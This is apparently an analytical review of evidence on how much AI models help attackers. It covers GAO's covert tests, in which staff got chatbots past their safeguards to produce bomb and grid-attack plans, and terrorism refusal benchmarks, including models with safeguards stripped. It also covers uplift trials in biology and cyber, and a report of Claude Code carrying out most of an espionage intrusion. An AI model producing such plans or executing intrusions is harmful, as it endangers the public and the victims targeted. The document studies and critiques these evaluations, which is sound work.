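Discovering a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps in an attack. An attacker who gets better at exploitation can make more use of flaws that others have already found, including published ones that a victim has been slow to fix, but finding zero-days takes skill at discovery. Epoch's finding therefore supports concern about attacks that use already discovered flaws more firmly than concern about attackers finding zero-days.

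Mythos Preview also shows why tests of what a model can do should be separate from tests of what attackers can get from it. In April, Anthropic decided who could use the model, so nearly all attackers had no access to its abilities. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. After that, what an attacker could get depended largely on how well those safeguards worked.

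### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tried to obtain plans for an attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four platforms produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were for a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing material or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got past them each time with common techniques.

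The investigators assigned platforms to the two scenarios at random and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so their results can't show whether a difference between two platforms comes from the platform, the scenario or luck. GAO didn't reveal which platform produced which plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still objected to the comparison between models.

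GAO's testers got a plan from all four platforms, which is useful evidence for the general finding even though the sample is small. If testers like these could get a plan only half the time, they would succeed on all four platforms about once in sixteen tries. If the tests are treated as equivalent, the lower limit on the true success rate is about 47% at the usual 95% level of confidence. So it is fairly safe to say that persistent and capable testers could get such a plan from a leading product at least about half the time. It is less clear whether an agitated nineteen-year-old could do the same, and GAO notes that the time needed may depend on the user's experience.

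Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told an interviewer that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts from the test. The company classed about a third of the responses as benign, another third as refusals, and the rest as redirections towards something less harmful. Those categories leave almost no room for harmful answers, yet Walsh said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after". Either the harmful answers were too few to show in the rounded figures, or the company counted parts of the plan as harmless. In both cases, the safeguards could fail even though most answers were safe, because the testers needed only one complete plan.

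GAO also makes a claim about uplift. It concedes that the information wasn't new, but says that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed the platforms, so "within hours" is a measurement. But neither its summary nor the press accounts describe a control group that planned the same attacks with a search engine and a library, so "weeks or months" seems to be an informed judgement.

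The claim that AI saves time may well be right, since chatbots are good at gathering scattered information into a plan. But the importance of the saving depends on its size. A chatbot saves competent investigators at most three days if that is how long they would have needed without AI, but if they would have needed three months, it removes a period in which many people would lose interest or attract attention. GAO could have estimated the saving more closely, with little extra work, by giving a second group of staff the same scenarios without AI.

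An attacker with a plan would still have to obtain the materials, build something that worked and avoid arrest. Byman and Subrahmanian expect untrained people to fail at these steps.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. FedScoop reports that the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. This is a better check than many model tests include, because it separates plans that would work from plans that only sound convincing.

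The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic said it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Layered protection also matters when interpreting the test, because GAO's staff faced no penalty when a platform suspended an account, whereas a real plotter might have given their name, card number and location to a company that can call the police. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many referrals came in time to prevent harm.

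### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

GAO spent hours on each of four products, whereas Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models short questions in the first round of its benchmark, in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. It had listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. Each test consisted of one question and one answer in English, and the testers did not try to overcome refusals. They also varied the stated purpose of each request, which could be harmful, neutral or benign.

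Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release that introduced the results, gives these main figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused fully | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal and then supplied the content | 15% |
| Responses that gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds | about a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
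| Compliance with the same requests when the user stated a benign purpose | 42% |

The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of requests about some other types of weapon. Hadley concludes that developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, so the ranking didn't separate closed models from open ones.

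These averages come from an unusual set of models. Only four of the 27 were closed. Two others were open-weight models from which third parties had stripped the safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and "complied" covers everything short of a full refusal, those two produced about seven of the 43 percentage points of responses that weren't full refusals. On those assumptions, the other 25 models fully refused about 61% of requests. That is still low for requests of this kind, but neither average shows how often a typical person would be refused, because people don't use the 27 models equally.

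The benchmark compares answers with a baseline, which makes it more useful than a count of refusals. For each prompt, Tech Against Terrorism had software run the equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders scored how far the model's answer went beyond that. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate. On those subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine gave at least one that was technically accurate and detailed enough to act on.

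The simulated searcher may not search as a person would. If the software searched badly, the models would look more helpful than they are, and if it found things that a novice would overlook, they would look less helpful. Hadley defines uplift as the difference a model makes to the information someone receives. A trial measures the difference it makes to what people manage to do, which could be much smaller, or larger if a chatbot encourages someone to continue who would otherwise have given up. Hadley thinks this second possibility is important. He argues that the usual objection assumes one decisive disclosure, whereas a long exchange can correct small mistakes, settle doubts and make an isolated person feel that someone takes the project seriously. A benchmark of single questions can't test this, so his argument about encouragement needs other evidence.

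Hadley describes every figure as a lower bound because the testers asked once and did not try again. He is right about how much a determined user could extract from the same models, and GAO's results support him. But the figures aren't necessarily a lower bound on danger, because even if a third of responses contain something that a search would miss, fewer than one user in a thousand might be able to use it.

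Tech Against Terrorism expanded the test in October 2026 to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Some requests began with the user saying they were a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

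The second condition is strict. A model that handles 99.5% of dangerous requests safely would have a 78% chance of at least one lapse over 300 such requests, and a single lapse means failure. A model with a lapse rate of one in a thousand would still fail about a quarter of the time. The rule makes sense if one answer is enough to do serious damage, since an attacker can ask as often as they like. But the share of models that fail depends on how many questions the testers ask, so a longer test will make the same models look worse.

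The October sample also included models whose safeguards had been removed, and all of them failed. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that, in the most striking example, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about three without its safeguards. Meta replied that its systems undergo rigorous safety testing and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use. That reply does not address a copy that someone else has altered and runs on their own computer.

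### Chatbots and a user who says he is thirteen

In March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, and the broadcaster CNN used accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, to ask ten popular chatbots for help with violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten assisted, across more than 700 responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange. Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

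The two exceptions, Snapchat's My AI and Claude, refused 54% and 68% of the time, according to Briefly's *Most chatbots will help plan school shootings*, so "eight of ten" doesn't mean that the other two always refused. If the researchers divided the responses about equally, each chatbot gave about 70, and each refusal rate has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The difference between My AI and Claude could therefore be chance, but the difference between either of them and a chatbot that nearly always helped is too large to be chance.

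Very little of this was uplift. For example, some of the responses contained maps of school campuses, which a teenager could find in seconds. The test is useful for showing whether a chatbot takes account of what the user said earlier. A question about materials may be innocent by itself but alarming from someone who has just talked about a bombing. The researchers found Claude particularly good at making that connection. A chatbot that misses it will treat a frightening conversation as a series of ordinary questions, and the company may lose its chance to step in, which matters more for a child in distress than how rare the information was.

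### When safeguards can be removed

The layers of protection that companies described to GAO all apply to models that the companies run themselves. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, and other people can remove its training to refuse harmful requests, though this sometimes makes the model work less well. Only the altered model's ability then limits how much it can help someone willing to use it.

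An attacker can choose between the two sorts of model, so the help within reach is roughly the larger of two quantities:

what the best closed product gives despite its safeguards, or what the best open-weight model can do without any

Better safeguards reduce what a model will provide but don't change what it can do. A closed model's safeguards withhold a great deal from attackers if it is far more capable than any open-weight model, but almost nothing from an attacker who knows how to get and run an open-weight model of equal ability.

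Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in computer security. With that lag, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January would reach open-weight models in July or August. Safeguards on the closed model can delay attackers' access by about that long, and defenders can use the time. Giving an advanced model to selected organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, only helps if they find and repair their security flaws before attackers have something similar.

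The lag is an average over many tasks, and individual releases can differ from it. Hadley cites a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model that Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The safeguards on Moonshot's hosted version didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. The step averages don't directly measure the damage a model could enable, since an attack that stalls halfway may achieve nothing. A model that reaches step 17 could still be valuable to a criminal skilled enough to complete the remaining steps, but almost worthless to a novice.

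The largest open models are also too big to run on home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Hadley accepts that an individual couldn't run it at home. He calls this a logistical obstacle and expects it to disappear as soon as someone with the equipment offers a stripped version as a service. But such a service would put a provider back between the attacker and the model, and police could seize the provider's records. A state would avoid this by running the model itself.

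Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 pages promoting models without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. It found no evidence that extremist organisations were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. Most people who download these models presumably have other reasons, such as research, writing fiction or frustration with other models' refusals.

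### Four errors to look for

A reader who meets a new test of this kind can check it for four common errors.

1. **The test has no baseline.** A score above that of experts doesn't supply one, because the people of most concern aren't experts. "The model gave dangerous information" and "the model gave information that was hard to get" are different findings, and headlines tend to turn the first into the second.

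2. **The graders know the aim.** A specialist who knows that a plan came from a chatbot, in a study of terrorism, may judge it more harshly than the same plan from a library. Specialists also fill gaps from their own knowledge without noticing, so a plan can look complete to them and be useless to a beginner. Researchers can guard against this by mixing AI-assisted plans with plans that people wrote unaided and hiding which is which. They can also have two graders mark each plan separately and publish how often they disagreed.

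3. **Nobody carried out the plan.** GAO didn't stage an attack or validate every step, as Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026) points out, and no responsible tester could. If a plan has ten steps and a novice would manage each of them 80% of the time, the novice will complete the whole plan about one time in nine, even if every instruction is right.

4. **The models are out of date.** GAO ran its tests in the spring and released the results on November 18, by which time all four companies said they had changed their products. The error can run either way. Newer safeguards may block what worked in April, while newer models can do more if the safeguards fail. Open-weight models had also had about seven months to catch up. If Epoch's estimate for computer security holds for planning of this kind, then by the time the public read about the four chatbots, anyone could download a model of similar ability,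 with no company in a position to suspend the account.

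## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Trials with people can show whether it helps, but few have had more than a handful of participants, and their results seem to conflict at first. In the largest laboratory trial, slightly fewer beginners finished the work with AI than without it. In a study of biology problems solved at a computer, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

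### How researchers build a trial

Participants stand in for attackers, so researchers recruit people with roughly the same skills as the attackers they are studying. A trial with undergraduates tests how much AI helps novices and reveals little about how much it would help a trained microbiologist.

The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, a condition that gets harder to arrange every year because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants may also use a commercial chatbot at home or hear from a friend in the other group what the AI recommended. Such exposure makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises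 to 15%, so the measured effect shrinks from a tripling to a doubling.

The outcome a trial measures has to be something that AI can't improve just by writing well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a model may raise people's scores through fluent, lengthy answers without making them any more capable. This could distort a specialist's opinion of an essay, but not a count of living cells. Registering the main outcome in advance also helps, because a team that measures twenty unrelated things will find, on average, one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level by luck alone. The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for any new claim that AI caused an effect.

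A longer trial gives people time to learn both the work and the AI, but it costs more, and developers are more likely to replace the model before the trial ends. Pay can also affect the results, because a volunteer on an hourly wage may give up where a committed attacker would carry on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that incentives can change performance dramatically.

To decide how many participants to recruit, researchers guess what share of people will succeed with and without AI, then calculate how large the groups must be to tell those two rates apart. If they overestimate the success rates, the trial ends with too few successes to compare.

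For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run these trials. The interviewees repeatedly had trouble applying the usual statistical methods, because these assume a fixed treatment, such as a drug, whereas models change from month to month and people vary in how well they use them. The remedies they described include shared task libraries and systems that track model versions.

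### Plans on paper

In the cheapest trials, which need no laboratory, participants write a plan for an attack, some with an AI model's help and some without, and specialists grade the plans. Soice and colleagues ran a forerunner of these studies in a classroom in 2023. RAND and OpenAI published controlled versions in 2024, and Anthropic ran its own exercise with Claude in 2025.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
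|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Non-scientists in a classroom | None | Chatbots gave them information useful for both research and harm, but the exercise could not measure uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet, with or without a model from mid-2023 | No significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
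| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups, of about 8 to 10 | Internet, with or without Claude | Much better plans, though still with critical errors |

RAND's p-value means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one it saw would occur about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. The results get stronger towards the bottom of the table, perhaps because the models improved. But OpenAI and Anthropic also gave participants versions with fewer safeguards, so refusals hindered them less.

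*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, mostly Amazon researchers, tested a model before its release. The participants had at most part of an undergraduate education in the relevant science. One group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. The specialists who graded the plans didn't know which group had written them.

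The graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert teacher's. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, because in the other fields the plans written without the model were not clearly worse. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the estimated gain for revised plans on the second day includes any improvement that a night's sleep and a fresh look would have brought.

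### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI help with hands-on biology that had 153 participants. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. According to the paper, public studies of such help before 2026 had ten participants or fewer.

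Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody practised a complete procedure.

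The researchers assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and forums they could read but not post to, while firewalls blocked AI tools. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know whose they were. Four people in the comparison group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

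Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

People with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is significant at the usual 5% level but not at the stricter 0.5% level, and it was one of several comparisons. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results aren't independent, because people who get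 ahead at an early step tend to stay ahead at later ones.

Hong and colleagues also combined the three core tasks with two others in a single Bayesian model, which used results on tasks that many people finished to help estimate the effect on tasks that few did. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

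The same model estimates a gain of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For an attack that takes a chain of steps, this is a better guide than cubing 1.42, which gives nearly 2.9, because it uses the results for those particular tasks. They include the DNA task, which slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

### What nine successes can rule out

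Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets its main result as "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a tripling, which lies outside the confidence interval, but not if it means a doubling.

If 4% of all novices could finish the core tasks without AI, and AI doubled this to 8%, a trial of this size would average about three successes without AI and six with it. When successes are this rare, a few people can reverse the result. The group without AI would have more successes than the AI group in about one trial in ten, and at least as many in nearly one in five.

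Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, as they observed, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with a conventional two-sided test.

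Other people guessed wrong too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The typical forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their error is a reason for caution about assessments in which specialists judge what a novice could do with a chatbot's answers.

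After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their typical estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Even with this fivefold gain, their estimate of the risk only about doubled, so they evidently thought most of the obstacles lay outside the tasks in the trial.

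The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project or hide from the police. But they had at most 156 hours, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home. A determined attacker could spend far longer and could learn to use the AI better.

### Where the participants failed

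The results give some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which supposedly takes an apprenticeship. Hong and colleagues write that this challenges the usual assumption, and it fits the view of Jia and colleagues that basic laboratory skills are a low barrier. Yet about 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the sequence, as one would expect if a chatbot can't pass on practical skill.

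In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the records to see where the AI group had gone wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to plan at a computer, choosing the right materials and method, before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, because they had requested them. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

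But many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had combined the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

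| The 77 people with AI, on the DNA task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Went wrong in planning | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not finish | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, nearly all the failures after people had requested materials seemed to result from a lack of practical skill. The recount traced about two-thirds of them to a bad plan, and the bad advice often came from the AI. Hong and colleagues had already seen in the transcripts that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, but their count did not show how many people this stopped.

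If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is an upper limit, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Relying on the notebooks could also overstate the benefit of a correct plan, because someone who started with the right plan, failed through clumsiness and then switched to a wrong one would count as a failure of planning.

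The trial is therefore much weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument than it first seemed. It doesn't refute the argument, though, because 59% of people with a workable plan still didn't finish. The recount covers only one task and only failures within the AI group, so it doesn't change the main comparison of four successes with five.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. One of them, Nelly Mak, also co-wrote SecureBio's earlier case against relying on tacit knowledge, so the conclusion fits a position she already held. The conclusion is easy to test because the tasks already exist and the new models are on sale.

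### Biology problems at a computer

The study with the fourfold gain, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 biology novices problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"), with no laboratory work. The problems came from eight sets of difficult tasks relevant to biological security, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices who could use several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

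That multiplier applies to a low base rate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the assisted novices still got most of the problems wrong. The problems were hard, though. Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The comparison somewhat favoured the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

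The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so many participants would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. The study therefore understates how much the models could have helped them.

Its design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Hundreds of answers from ten people tell us less about novices in general than the same number from hundreds of people would. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience worked on the other two sets, usually on one long task each. The researchers paid most of the people who answered the written questions by the hour, with no reward for doing well. They point out that this removed a motive to cheat, but it also gave people working without AI little reason to persist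 with a question they found baffling.

Even so, the gap between this study and the laboratory trial is probably too large to be due to chance. The interval for Active Site's typical task ends at 2.62, and this study's starts at 2.63. The comparison is rough because one study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks.

### Why help on paper doesn't carry over to the bench

A model's answer to a written problem can be the finished product, which the user only has to copy, but in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the instructions. Participants in the Active Site trial asked the models for step-by-step instructions and got them, but both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment, which is hard to convey in text.

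Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Wrong advice about materials can waste days and block every step that depends on them. The participants seem to have learned this from experience. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

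Some of the shortfall may come from how people used the models, but the evidence for this is weak. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment is often the quickest way to explain the problem. But on the cell-growing task, neither heavier use of the models nor more photographs predicted success.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's planning study found weak evidence for this, but nobody has tested it properly in a laboratory. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), considers studies of expert teams essential but much harder to run. Experts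 are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

### Breaking into practice networks

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out computer attacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people and gave half of them leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

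Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Most effects on whole attacks were not statistically significant. If novices made up about half of the sample, each group had roughly 40 of them, and with completion rates near 50% the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points. A trial of that size could easily fail to detect a true gain of 18 points.

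The result seems to contradict the idea that trained people gain more, but both could be true if AI's benefit depends on how difficult the task is relative to the person's skill. Skilled people may do well on an easy task without AI, so it adds little. On a hard task, novices may fail even with AI's help, and only people who are already close to succeeding can benefit. If so, neither group gains more in general, and a trial with only one level of difficulty will give a misleading answer about who does.

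Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally throughout. If AI did motivate them, that would fit Klempner's argument that AI keeps would-be attackers from dropping out.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison may also understate the time saved, because AI may have enabled weaker, slower participants to finish when they otherwise wouldn't have.

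Refusals took up participants' time and reduced the help they received. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured what ordinary products provided, refusals included, whereas Active Site had removed the filters from its models. In the computer-based biology study, the safeguards hardly mattered, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

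### How quickly the results go out of date

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had tested newer models on the same challenges. This time the models worked as agents, running commands themselves and continuing to work towards a goal. Two Claude 4.6 models were given access to a computer through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

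RAND's researchers operated the agents themselves instead of recruiting novices, and they had no comparison group. But they used plain instructions that contained no real knowledge of computer security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. When an agent does all the work, the user's skill hardly matters, so testing the model alone gives a fair estimate of what a novice could achieve with it.

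The practice systems had known flaws and nobody defending them. A real target may have staff, perhaps using AI themselves, who notice an intruder and shut them out. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders. At least once, an agent also had help that a first-time attacker wouldn't get, because it used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system.

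A model's performance depends on how much computing it can use, as well as on its age. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time AISI multiplied the computing available to a model by a given factor, the model improved by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who spends more may therefore get further than a trial with a fixed budget would suggest.

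Nobody has run a comparable repeat of the laboratory work. Developers released four frontier models during Active Site's eight-week trial, and six months passed between the last session and publication. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but the co-author writing for METR thinks people who can run such a trial are scarcer than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests of each new model can be trusted. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do with open-weight models.

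After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters typically predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before SecureBio and RAND showed how often bad advice had held people back. They had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold the first time, so they may now have overcorrected.

The success rate of beginners with a search engine but no AI should stay useful for longer than the estimate of AI's effect, because AI models improve every few months. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed widely about it. But it is based on five successes in 76, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

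Automation could make more laboratory work resemble the computer problems on which AI helped novices most, because users need less practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and repair machines that failed, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the Shanghai researchers did not measure how much a novice would gain from using the laboratory.

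## Recorded computer attacks by states and criminals

Computer attacks give outsiders their best view of how real attackers use AI. Model providers keep records of what customers ask for, security firms examine victims' networks, and careless attackers leave their own servers exposed. The resulting threat-intelligence reports describe real victims and defended networks, which trials such as RAND's do not include. But the reports have no comparison group, and the companies that write them choose what to leave out.

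### Reading a threat-intelligence report

Reports of these attacks differ in what their writers could see. A model provider can read the attacker's requests and the model's replies, so it has good evidence of what the AI did, but it may know little about what happened to the victim. An investigator who arrives after a break-in can see the damage but has to infer the AI's role from traces such as the style of the code. A provider also sees only its own customers' activity, so Anthropic can't tell what a group using Claude also did with ChatGPT, or with an open-weight model on the group's own computers.

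Evidence that an attacker writes in Russian doesn't show that they live in Russia, let alone work for its government.

Reports of attacks don't always distinguish between AI that advised the attackers, wrote code for them or carried out the steps itself. They also count different things as results. "Targeted" can describe an organisation that an attacker scanned, one that received a login attempt or one that lost data.

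The hardest question is whether the same people could have carried out the attack without AI. Reports seldom include the answer, so the reader has to judge from the attackers' resources and how much of their equipment already existed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, but doesn't publish its evidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

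The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave permission before major steps, such as breaking in or removing data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

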